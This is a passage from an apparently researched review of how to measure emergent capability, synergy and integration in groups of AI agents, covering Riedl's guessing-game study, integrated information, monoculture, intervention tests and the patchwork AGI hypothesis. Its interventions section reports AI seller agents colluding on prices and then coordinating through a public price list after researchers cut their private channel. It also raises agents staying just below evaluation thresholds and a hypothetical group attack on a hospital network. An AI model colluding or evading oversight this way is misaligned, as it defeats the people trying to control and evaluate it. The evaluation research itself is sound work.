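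Even this does not quite meet the practical criterion, because the proof requires Ψ itself to be positive. A corrected score can be positive when Ψ is negative, if Ψ is even lower in the shuffled data. When V has two categories, Ψ cannot exceed 1 bit, but the highest corrected score was 4.9, so the shuffled median for that group must have been about −3.9 or lower. The corrected scores are evidence of more synergy, or less redundancy, than in the shuffled data.

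Unexpectedly, the plain prompt also gave the clearest excess in Ψ (*p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and the theory-of-mind prompt the weakest (*p* = 0.02). The pairwise capacity test showed the same tendency, with significant results in 37% of individual groups with the plain prompt and 44% with personas, but only 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt.

A stricter version of the capacity test reversed this order. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and compared the agents with the mechanical midpoint strategy, only the theory-of-mind groups showed an excess (*p* = 0.025). With the same three categories but only steady trends removed, all groups except the theory-of-mind groups (*p* = 0.99) showed an excess. Riedl prefers the stricter null model because it tests for coordination more directly. That is sensible, but the finding is not yet secure because it depends so much on the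 choice of null model.

The theory-of-mind prompt had a much clearer effect on how predictable the group was. Riedl took three agents at a time and measured how much information their current guesses provided about the group's next error. This information was indistinguishable from zero with the other two prompts and clearly positive with the theory-of-mind prompt (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But the third agent added hardly any information to that from the best two. The addition was around zero with personas and with the theory-of-mind prompt, and only slightly positive with the plain prompt (*p* = 0.026). Riedl's explanation is that agents who receive only group feedback adjust to the total and cannot form more complicated arrangements with particular partners.

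Agents also settled into more distinct roles when they had personas, and more again with the theory-of-mind prompt. Some consistently guessed above their share and others below it. Which of the 20 personas a group contained made no detectable difference, so the personas may have helped simply by making identical models different from one another. There is good evidence that a few lines of prompt changed how these agents behaved as a group, but no evidence that this gave groups of GPT-4.1 a new capability, since they won about as often without those lines.

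### Synergy and success

Riedl also tested whether groups with more synergy were more likely to win. Groups stop playing once they win, so groups that keep failing have more time to develop patterns. To limit this bias, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. About 23% of groups had finished by then, so the analysis gave extra weight to similar groups to make up for their absence.

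Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, *p* = 0.014). With each additional unit of redundancy, the odds ratio for a one-unit increase in synergy was about 27% larger. This makes sense because winning the game requires agents to pursue the same target while making adjustments of different sizes. Agents that all follow the feedback share a goal but swing back and forth together, and agents that merely differ may cancel one another out.

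However, Riedl did not assign groups to different levels of synergy, so something else may explain both the pattern and the success. Riedl assigned the prompts at random and used them to estimate how much the theory-of-mind instruction raised the success rate through synergy. The estimate was 3.4 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0 to 7, *p* = 0.053), which is suggestive at best, given that the overall success rates did not differ.

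Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. The last column of the table gives the *p*-value of the pooled test of Ψ.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind | Pooled Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

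Personas raised Gemini's success rate by 15 percentage points and Qwen3's by 20, more than chance would usually produce. But models that succeeded more often did not consistently show stronger evidence of emergence. Gemini won most often but showed no pooled evidence of emergence on Ψ, although its corrected scores were positive with two of the prompts. The pooled capacity test was highly significant for all four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose groups lost about nine games in ten, so a group can evidently have measurable synergy and still be bad at its task.

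Told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, the Qwen3 agents kept rereading the instructions, because no whole number lies between the two. Some recognised that the other agents' guesses might have changed but could not decide how to respond. Riedl eventually added an instruction to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it more than once. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may handle the game differently.

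### The case for basing claims of emergence on synergy

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to adopt this decomposition as a common standard so that claims of emergence in AI can be compared. They argue that "synergy" can now mean an interaction between components inside a model, a group's advantage over separate agents, or the benefit a person gets from working with an AI. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. Anyone can then dispute a claim by showing that the synergy is absent or that a suitable null model produces just as much.

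Riedl and Rosas also apply the decomposition to cases where nobody has computed it in full. In one example, people answered questions alone and then with help from an AI. On questions the AI could not answer by itself, its answers carried almost no information about the right ones, yet people still did better with its help. Riedl and Rosas conclude that the gain came from the combination. They would count it as synergy even if the AI had only reminded people of something they already knew, because the knowledge appeared only when the two worked together. This is consistent with the definition, but it groups new abilities with existing ones that had not been drawn out before, and an evaluator would want to distinguish the two.

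Riedl and Rosas defend the decomposition against the objection that simpler measures are enough. They would keep those measures, but argue that the decomposition explains what each one captures. Ψ supports their point, because explaining why a negative value is inconclusive requires distinguishing synergy from redundancy. They make a similar argument about O-information, a single number that is positive when redundancy dominates a system and negative when synergy does. It needs less computation, but it gives only the balance between the two. These arguments are a strong defence of using the terms synergy and redundancy, but a weaker defence of requiring every claim of emergence to involve synergy, because a researcher could use the terms and still define emergence by success rates.

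Other researchers already use networks of hyperedges, like those in Spera's framework, to describe interactions among three or more parts. Riedl and Rosas answer that such a network shows which parts interact, but not whether they supply redundant, unique or synergistic information about an outcome. They also consider the objection that components of a model, groups of agents and human-AI teams are different phenomena. They accept that the mechanisms differ, but point to predictions that would test whether the comparison is useful. For example, they expect questions about other people's beliefs to increase synergy among the components of a single model, as they think theory-of-mind prompts do among agents. The evidence that these prompts increase synergy among agents is still thin, because Riedl's results depended heavily on the null model.

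They write that their criterion, unlike the emergent abilities of Wei and colleagues, does not depend on how anyone scores performance. This is doubtful, because somebody has to choose the outcome Y, and the scoring can enter there. Suppose a report needs two figures, and two agents each supply one, each independently getting it right half the time. If Y records which figures are right, each agent contributes 1 bit of its own, and on the natural reading there is no synergy. If Y records only whether the whole report is right, 0.3 to 0.5 bits of synergy appear, as with the payment that needs two approvals, even though the agents have done the same work. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect of all-or-nothing scoring in single models.

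### Synergy and group gain

Synergy is evidence about how an outcome depends on several agents jointly, but it does not show that the group outperforms a single agent. Riedl says explicitly that the experiment did not try to show this. A single agent would almost certainly do better in the guessing game if it could name the total directly, because it could find any target from 0 to 500 within nine rounds by halving the range each time. The game is hard only because ten agents have to produce the total together without seeing one another's guesses. Similarly, one agent that held both bits could compute their exclusive-or alone.

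Synergy is also common in random systems. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) generated large numbers of them and measured their O-information. Among systems of eight variables with bell-shaped distributions, they needed more than a thousand draws to find one that synergy did not dominate. They also proved that the average balance shifts towards synergy without limit as random systems grow. Real systems may differ from random ones, and groups of similar agents may well have much more redundancy. But if synergy is normal in large systems, finding some of it in a group is not remarkable. It would be informative to find more synergy than in a null model that shares the agents' habits and their common sources of information.

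The way agents are connected also affects the balance between synergy and redundancy, regardless of how well the group performs. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues proved that synergy can never dominate a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before. Agents that each work only from the previous agent's output will therefore never measure as mainly synergistic, even if they complete a job that none of them could do alone. If several agents instead gather independent material and an orchestrator combines it into a report, redundancy can never dominate, regardless of the report's quality.

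This measure also cannot detect synergy in a group's success if the group succeeds every time. The outcome never varies, so it has zero entropy and the agents carry no information about it. A group that broke into a hospital's network on every attempt would score zero, even if every member would fail alone. An evaluator could look for synergy in another outcome, such as the route the attack takes, but would still need the group's success rate to know that the group is dangerous.

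## What makes integration across agents hard to measure?

Integration is the degree to which agents work as one connected system. Ten agents that all switch to a new plan at the same moment are integrated. So are a searcher, a parser and a programmer whose work combines into a financial report, although they behave nothing alike. Riedl and Rosas associate acting alike with redundancy and complementary work with synergy, and warn that the word "integration" mixes the two. A single integration score can therefore stay the same while a group changes from doing complementary work to acting alike.

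### Integrated information

The best-known attempt to put integration into one number comes from research on consciousness. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues proposed integrated information, written Φ (phi), as a measure of how conscious a brain is. Researchers still dispute that use, but the calculation works for any system whose parts change over time. It compares how well the whole system predicts its own future with how well each part predicts its own:

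Φ = *I*(X_t;X_{t+τ}) − Σ *I*(M_{k,t};M_{k,t+τ}),

where X is the state of the whole group, the M_k are the parts into which the analyst divides it, and τ is the time delay. The table applies this to three pairs of agents, each of which displays one random bit.

| Pair | Whole | Parts | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent copies the other's last bit | 2 | 0 + 0 | 2 |
| Each agent repeats its own bit | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
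| Both agents repeat the same bit | 1 | 1 + 1 | −1 |

The agents in the last row always agree, yet their integration is negative because the sum counts their shared bit twice. The same double counting makes Ψ negative in groups with a lot of redundancy.

Roughly speaking, Φ uses the division of a group into two parts that loses the least information. Ten agents can be divided into two parts in 511 ways, and 20 agents in 524,287 ways.

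Researchers proposed alternative measures of integrated information because earlier ones could be negative and required heavy computation. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classifies the possible measures by three choices, which together allow 420 combinations. Only a handful have the properties Tegmark considers essential, and some of those are identical.

*Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six measures in simulations and found that no two agreed throughout. In the simplest test, two connected units also received random noise, part of it from a common source. As the common part grew, one measure rose without limit, one did not change, three fell to zero, and the sixth, Φ, became negative. The measures agreed better on networks of eight units without common noise, where five of the six were highest for a ring in which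 each unit influences only the next. AI agents that share a model and a task have much common input, so they resemble the case in which the measures disagree most.

### Integrated information in human groups

Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, calculated Φ from recordings of 68 four-person groups working on tasks such as brainstorming and solving puzzles. Groups with higher Φ tended to have higher collective intelligence, a score summarising performance across the tasks. The correlation (*r* = 0.37) accounts for about 14% of the variance in that score. Engel and Malone also found higher Φ among the editors of better Wikipedia articles, and a rise in the Φ of internet traffic over six years.

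These results suggest that Φ measures something relevant to teamwork, but they do not show that integration caused the better performance. Engel and Malone note that a simpler measure, such as how evenly the members took part, might predict performance just as well.

Later work on AI has mostly looked inside single models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measured synergy and redundancy between pairs of attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text, and found that synergy dominated in the middle layers. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) also studied one model at a time, and replaced Φ with a simpler quantity because the computation required for Φ grows exponentially with the number of units.

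*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) used mutual information between agents' internal states to find agents that work together. It tested the method on separate learning agents, but in its language-model experiment the "agents" were positions in a text that one model was reading. The closest equivalent for groups of language-model agents is Riedl's test, which found that a third agent adds almost nothing to the best two.

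### Who belongs to the group

An analyst has to decide who is in the group before measuring it. Engel and Malone counted everyone who had edited a Wikipedia article in the previous 30, 60 or 90 days. For internet traffic, they could analyse only about 100 computers at a time, out of 200,000 or more. Φ rose over the years when they chose computers by following the connections between them, but showed no significant trend when they chose computers at random.

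Groups of AI agents can have even less definite boundaries. An orchestrator may start a helper for one job and stop it a minute later, and agents may read a forum where unknown agents post. Wrongly including even one agent can change the result. Adding a third agent that works entirely alone to the pair that copy each other's bits lowers Φ from 2 to 0, because separating the third agent from the pair loses no information.

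A practical way to define the group is to record which agents can message one another or change one another's files, and count the connected ones as members. The analyst can then repeat the calculation without the doubtful members.

### Parts, macro variables and time steps

Φ also depends on the time delay. If two agents copy each other's bits every round, each bit is back where it started after two rounds. Φ is 2 for a delay of one round but 0 for a delay of two, because each agent's current bit perfectly predicts its own bit two rounds later.

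Engel and Malone chose the delay at which average Φ was highest, about two seconds for face-to-face groups. That is a plausible time for one person to respond to another, but choosing the delay that maximizes Φ makes integration look stronger. For internet traffic they used steps of 100 milliseconds, and steps of 50 and 150 milliseconds gave similar results.

AI agents don't share a natural time scale. One may reply in two seconds while another runs a test for an hour. Counting messages instead of seconds avoids long gaps, but it treats a one-word reply and a fifty-page report as equal steps.

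The choice of parts can hide an interaction. If the analyst of the financial report treats the parser and the programmer as one part, their exchange becomes internal to that part and no longer counts. The analyst must also choose a macro variable. Riedl used the group's total error and also tried the combination of guesses that varied most.

Riedl and Rosas recommend that researchers choose the parts, the outcome and the time delay on theoretical grounds, and report at least one alternative for each. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on a particular choice, though not which choice is right.

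### Rival definitions of redundancy

Riedl and Rosas point out that some of the properties researchers want from a definition of redundancy are incompatible, so no definition can satisfy everyone. The disagreement is sometimes less serious than it sounds, because the data limit the possible answers. For the payment that two agents must approve, the decisions carry 0.81 bits together and 0.31 bits each. The equations for two agents then give

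Syn = 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 + Red = 0.19 + Red.

Redundancy must lie between 0 and 0.31 bits, so synergy must lie between 0.19 and 0.50 bits. Any definition that satisfies the equations gives some synergy here. If the synergy range for another group included zero, whether that group showed synergy would depend on the definition. The range is therefore more informative than a single figure.

The equation also shows a mistake in one of Riedl's checks. Riedl repeated the analysis with a definition that tends to overestimate redundancy, and describes the resulting synergy estimates as more conservative. But for two agents the data determine the difference between synergy and redundancy, so overestimating redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount. A conservative check would use a definition that gives low redundancy.

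### Too little data

Small samples make information estimates too high. Suppose two agents flip coins independently for two rounds. In a quarter of cases, each gets one head and one tail, so one agent's record appears to predict the other's perfectly and the estimate is 1 bit. In all other cases it is 0. The average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of possible states. Riedl's pairwise test has to estimate how often each of the four joint states leads to each of the four at the next step. That makes 16 combinations, but a game of ten rounds has only nine transitions. With three categories for each agent instead of two, there are 81 combinations.

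Riedl tried to limit the bias by using two categories and adding half an imaginary observation to each combination, so that none was empty. With 16 combinations, this adds eight imaginary observations, which have almost as much weight as the nine real transitions in a ten-round game. Comparing the result with shuffled data is a better safeguard, because the shuffled data have a similar bias.

Researchers can also collect far more data on AI agents than on people, since they can run the same group hundreds of times. But combining rounds or runs assumes that the group's behavior stays the same, which isn't true of agents that learn during a task. Engel and Malone made this assumption without testing it. Riedl and Rosas suggest first testing the whole analysis on artificial data with a known answer, such as the exclusive-or and the copied coin flip.

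In large groups the calculation may fail. Engel and Malone's method gave no value or an impossible one for 19.5% of the Wikipedia cases and 67% of the internet cases. They repeatedly removed the members whose activity varied least until they got a usable value. Such members contribute little information, so removing them probably had little effect on Φ, but the resulting value describes a somewhat different group.

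### Turning text into variables

Agents exchange long messages, but the formulas for integration need variables with a manageable number of values. Engel and Malone recorded only who was speaking or typing, so a greeting and the solution to a puzzle counted equally. For online groups, they treated each line of chat as one time step, so only one person could be active at a time. This made the members' states depend on one another even if nobody read anyone else's messages.

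Researchers can keep more of the meaning by using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents talked in pairs over 40 rounds, and the researchers tracked how far each side moved towards the other's way of expressing things. They also measured how similar the agents were to one another before any convergence. Without that baseline, they could mistake initial similarity for an effect of the conversation.

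Similarity between embeddings is a reasonable measure of whether agents think alike but a poor measure of whether they complement one another. Two agents that write different halves of a report produce dissimilar texts, but so do two unrelated agents. Embeddings also make the shortage of data worse because they typically contain hundreds of numbers. Sorting just ten of these into high and low gives 1,024 possible states.

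For a specific task, recording particular facts is often better. In the financial report, an experimenter could note whether each figure from the parser is correct and whether it appears in the trend analysis. This gives a few variables with clear meanings, but it misses any influence the experimenter did not think to look for.

### Too many terms

The decomposition has four terms for two agents, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five, and more than 7.8 million for six. The number grows quickly because information can be available in many combinations of places, for example from agent 1 alone and also from agents 2 and 3 together. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition impractical for six or more agents.

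They describe several alternatives to a full decomposition. Researchers can calculate only the terms of interest, or use a reduced decomposition whose length grows in proportion to the number of agents. They can analyse small subsets, such as the 120 groups of three among ten agents, and combine the results. They can also use a summary measure such as O-information, or treat each team as a single source. Grouping twenty agents into research, coding and review teams would require only 18 terms, but the analysis would miss all interaction within each team.

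Liardi and colleagues point out that many current methods stop at three or four variables. Subsets that small may miss much of the synergy in large groups.

A fall in O-information could mean more synergy or less redundancy. Pérez-Reche describes an extension that recalculates it with each agent left out in turn, which shows whether that agent adds mainly synergy or mainly redundancy. For ten agents, this takes 11 calculations. Riedl and Rosas also advise reporting how strongly the agents depend on one another overall, because this helps show whether synergy or redundancy has changed.

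### Copies that act alike without interacting

Dependence between agents does not show that they interact, even with unlimited data and an agreed definition. Anthropic asked 30 agents running on the same model to build a game together. In an early version of the experiment, all 30 started at once, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. That title turned up in separate runs, so messages between the agents cannot explain it, but the agents did have the same model and instructions.

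*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this monoculture and distinguishes it from conformity, in which agents influence one another. Monoculture exists before the agents exchange any messages. Both can lead a group to agree on a wrong answer, but keeping the agents apart until they have answered prevents only conformity.

The effect of monoculture can be large. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents made errors on the same forecasting questions. For copies of one model, the average correlation was 0.68. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ between *N* forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

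*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Ten copies of an agent are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A prediction market made up of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

Using different models only partly helps. The same study found a correlation of 0.40 between different models, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, this would happen 33% of the time by chance.

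*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common. The study defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

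Whether an information measure detects monoculture depends on how the experimenter collects the data. Suppose that, for each project, a model favours one of two branch names, and each copy picks the favourite 90% of the time without communicating with the others. Two copies will agree 82% of the time. If the experimenter repeats one project many times, the mutual information between the copies is zero, because the favourite never changes and one copy's choice adds no information about the other's. If the experimenter pools many projects, with each name the favourite in half of them, the mutual information is 0.32 bits, because one copy's choice is evidence of which name is the favourite and therefore of what the other copy will pick.

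A good null model is therefore an artificial group made of agents from separate runs of the same task. These agents share a model and instructions but cannot have influenced one another. If they are as similar as agents from the same run, interaction is not needed to explain the similarity. The comparison is harder when a group receives feedback during the task, as in Riedl's guessing game, because agents from separate runs will have received different feedback.

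### A thousand agents that converged

Agents can also come to agree because they influence one another. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reported on an experiment where the agreement was hard to explain any other way. The research is from De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in revised form in 2026.

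Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, split equally across the group. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw all the others' current choices and chose again. It had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt did not instruct it to seek agreement. Because models tend to choose some names more often than others, De Marzo and colleagues used arbitrary letters as names and randomly swapped them during the experiment. This control, which the branch-name example lacked, prevented a shared bias towards one letter from pulling the whole group towards one option.

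Nearly all the models followed the same formula. If *m* is the first option's lead, as a share of the group, the chance that an agent chooses that option is

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", is the strength of the pull towards the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so that *m* is 0.2. With β = 0, the next agent in effect tosses a coin. With β = 1, it picks the first option about 60% of the time, which merely matches the current share. With β = 3, it does so 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow.

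A group can reach full agreement within a reasonable time only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β also fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could practically reach agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though the GPT-4 Turbo figure includes only one full simulation with 1,000 agents. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

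This agreement is strong evidence of interaction, but not of a new capability, since any agent could have chosen either option alone. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Once all 1,000 agents agree and stop changing, Φ is zero, just as synergy is zero for a group that always succeeds. An analyst who looked only at the final state would therefore miss the interaction that produced it.

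In many groups, shared preferences and interaction both affect the outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, separated the two by measuring each model's preference between two words before any interaction. Simulated copies of the model then interacted in pairs, gaining points when they chose the same word and losing points when they did not. Groups sometimes amplified the initial preference, sometimes developed one where there had been none, and sometimes reversed it. With one pair of words, a single Llama agent favoured one word but groups of six or more settled on the other, a reversal that a shared initial preference cannot explain.

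### Interventions

The most direct way to find out whether interaction matters is to change it and see what happens.

| Intervention | What a fall in performance suggests |
|---|---|
| Cut the channel between agents | The agents benefit from having the channel |
| Swap in a message from another task | They use what the message contains |
| Replace one agent's message with the receiver's own | A separate partner adds something |
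| Remove a member | The others cannot make up for its absence |

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) compared groups of five agents with and without a message board. A board lets agents communicate, but it may also help an agent that uses it only to keep its own notes. Testing agents with a board that shows them only their own posts would separate the benefit of note-taking from the benefit of communication.

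Removing one communication channel may also leave another open. In an Anthropic experiment, agents competing as sellers agreed on minimum prices through a private channel. After the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public price list to match one another's prices to the penny. To find out whether the agents were responding to one another or just reasoning alike, an experimenter would have to hide the list as well.

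Changing the content of messages gives more precise evidence. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studied agents that exchange lists of numbers instead of text. It replaced real messages with zeros, random numbers of similar size and spread, the receiver's own message, or messages from other questions. Messages from other questions are the most useful control because they look like real ones but contain the wrong information.

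*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) found that the effects of a communication channel can work in opposite directions, so a group's overall score can conceal them. Suppose a pair of agents solves 70% of tasks with real messages, 60% with none, 50% with messages from other tasks, and 68% when the receiver gets its own message back. Receiving an irrelevant message lowers the score by 10 points, and replacing it with the real one raises the score by 20, so the channel's net gain is 10 points. The partner's message raises the score only 2 points more than the receiver's own message does.

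The effect of removing agents is harder to interpret when they duplicate or depend on one another's work. If two agents both find a company's revenue, removing either one makes no difference, and only removing both shows that the group needs the figure. If every payment requires approval from two agents, removing either one stops all payments, so adding the two effects gives a loss of 200%. A thorough test therefore has to remove combinations of agents, and measures of synergy can suggest which combinations to try first. Riedl and Rosas report that disabling the more synergistic attention heads in a model hurt its performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones.

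For tasks that no agent can attempt alone, Riedl and Rosas recommend assigning agents to groups at random, preferably several times, and rating their skills on other tasks. Suppose an experimenter sorts 20 agents into five groups of four and reshuffles them ten times. If groups that include a certain agent do better on average, that agent probably contributes something in any group. If two agents do well only when they are together, the gain probably comes from the combination. Reshuffling works only if the agents differ in some lasting way, such as their tools, memory or underlying model, because otherwise it changes nothing.

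### Merged code and shared code

Engineers often use simpler measures suited to a particular kind of work. In a later version of the game project, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. It measured the share of proposed code changes that the group merged into the main version, and how much the agents worked on the same files.

Anthropic defines code sharing for one agent and one file as the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. It then averages this over the agent's files, weighting each file by the proportion the agent wrote. For example, an agent that wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An agent scores zero if no other agent wrote any part of its files.

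Merge rate and code sharing have to be read together. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and the groups merged few of them. With 80 agents, these groups proposed 876 and 980 changes. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Anthropic describes them as "hardly working together at all". Only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

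Low code sharing is not always a failure, however. Good programmers often divide a project into modules so that they do not have to edit one another's files, and agents might agree on such a division through their forum. Agents that each built an unrelated piece would score just as low. An evaluator could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the modules call one another and whether the combined program works. None of Anthropic's groups did well by that standard, because the finished games were consistently poor, even those by Sonnet 5.

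## Can an emergent capability be recognised in systems already in use?

In a laboratory, researchers can choose a group's members, set its task and repeat the task with messages between members blocked. Agents in everyday use find partners while they work, often belong to different companies and seldom do exactly the same job twice. Anyone assessing what such a group can do has to work from records of what it did, which rarely show what the members would have achieved alone.

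### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build it as a single system and can test it before release. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that AGI might instead first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents, none of which is general by itself.

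The argument starts from the observation that AI models can solve very hard problems yet fail easy ones. Agents with different tools and instructions have different weaknesses, so a network that sends each job to a suitable agent could do much more than any one of them. Such networks are also cheaper, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs, and standard communication protocols let agents from different developers work together. The greater capability could emerge slowly as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Nobody would have to intend it, so it might go unnoticed for some time.

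This is a forecast, and it depends on single models staying uneven in ability. If one model fills its own gaps first, the patchwork will not be the first AGI. The experimental evidence so far is mixed. As models improve, groups usually gain less over a single agent, but stronger models also cooperate better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. That is a separate claim about what happens after AGI exists.

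### Four signs and the data they need

The main criterion Tomašev and colleagues suggest is that a network routinely solves tasks none of its agents can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They add three measurements for tracking this in practice.

| Sign | Data needed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Groups routinely solve tasks that no member can, in many fields | Success rates of the group and of each member on the same tasks | Members may lack only tools or attempts |
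| The best groups manage harder and harder tasks | A scale of difficulty, with the cost of each success | Cheaper computing buys more attempts |
| New collaborations yield new capabilities at a rising rate | Who worked with whom, with tests before and after | More combinations produce more finds, some by chance |
| Stable, dense clusters form in the graph of interactions | Message logs and lasting identities for agents | Heavy traffic may achieve nothing |

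The first sign takes the definition of an emergent capability relative to a group's members and adds the requirement that the capability span a range of fields. The tasks in each field must require several agents. Counting the fields the network covers is not enough, because ten specialists that never exchange a message can together cover ten fields, which none of them covers alone.

The members' individual success rates are the hardest data to get. A log might show that a group prepared 500 tax returns correctly, but not how many of them each member could have prepared alone. An evaluator can sometimes find out afterwards by giving a random sample of the finished jobs to each agent separately, and to one agent with all the group's tools. This is possible with tax returns but much harder with a negotiation, because the other side would not behave the same way twice.

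Falling prices affect the second sign. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem in 1% of independent attempts, and a company can afford ten attempts this year, which gives it about a 10% chance of at least one success. The same money would buy 40 attempts next year and 160 the year after, raising the chance to about 33% and then 80%. The record for difficulty would rise quickly even though the agents had not learned to cooperate any better.

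The number of agents can distort the third sign in a similar way. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so if a fixed share of pairs can do something new, doubling the population roughly quadruples the discoveries. Testing all 4,950 pairs at the usual 5% significance level would also produce about 250 false discoveries even if no pair had gained a new capability.

To find stable clusters, an observer has to know which agent is which. Tomašev and colleagues point out that owners may copy agents or delete and restart them, and that agents may create their own helpers. Two agents that work together for a week but restart every day under new names would look like seven short-lived pairs. They propose a controlled market in which every agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. That would provide good records of what agents do, but only inside the market.

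The records also have to include people, or the agents will get credit for human work. According to Tomašev and colleagues, a network that sets its own goals and hires a person for a few narrow jobs would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

The signs are more useful together. An evaluator can use a dense cluster to choose which agents to test, then compare the cluster with its individual members to see whether the group has gained a capability. Tomašev and colleagues would look especially for a jump in problem-solving that coincides with more resources and closer coordination.

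They also think the change may be gradual, so observers should track growth rates as well as thresholds. This is sensible because a group that succeeds 79% of the time differs little from one that succeeds 81% of the time, even if the threshold is 80%. Agents might also learn to stay just below a known threshold. But a trend predicts the future only if the process behind it stays the same.

### A transition that tests of single agents would miss

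Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, presents a mathematical model of agents that divide into roles without anyone assigning them. Agents meet in pairs, and each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, they obstruct each other and each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3 points. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. If self-interested agents cannot tell which of them should go, they end up choosing at random and average 2.5 points each.

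They can do better by using their past behaviour as a signal:

1. Each agent has a record of its earlier choices, which fades over time.
2. When two agents meet, each gets an imprecise view of how their records compare.
3. The agent that appears to have gone more often in the past goes, and the other defers.
4. Each choice enters the agent's record and makes the same choice more likely next time.

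Small differences between agents therefore either fade away or reinforce themselves. The result depends on the loop gain,

Λ = (β/γ) × √(2T/π) × (1 − ρ)/σ × u,

where β is how strongly choices affect the record and γ is how fast the record fades. An agent takes T looks at the comparison before choosing, each with a typical error of σ. The correlation between partners' records is ρ, and u is how much weight this kind of encounter gives to the records. If Λ is below 1, differences fade. Above 1, they grow until the population has split into leaders and followers.

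Only T among these quantities describes the agents' own ability. The operator of the platform where they meet can influence the rest. Suppose β/γ, T, σ and u all equal 1 and partners meet at random, so that ρ is 0. Then Λ is 0.80 and no roles form. If the operator makes the records easier to read, so that σ falls to 0.7, Λ rises to 1.14 and the population divides. Alternatively, the operator could double Λ by pairing agents with partners of opposite standing. The agents' abilities are unchanged, so Puelma Touzel concludes that tests of single agents would not detect the transition. Below some minimum level of ability, however, even the best matching produces no roles.

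Real agents would meet in many kinds of situation, each with its own threshold. If the thresholds are close together, many roles appear at once. Puelma Touzel compares two populations in which one role appears when the leading gain reaches 1. All the other roles appear at a gain of 13 in the first population and 104 in the second. The two histories are identical until the gain reaches 13, so an observer could not tell the populations apart before then by extrapolating the trend.

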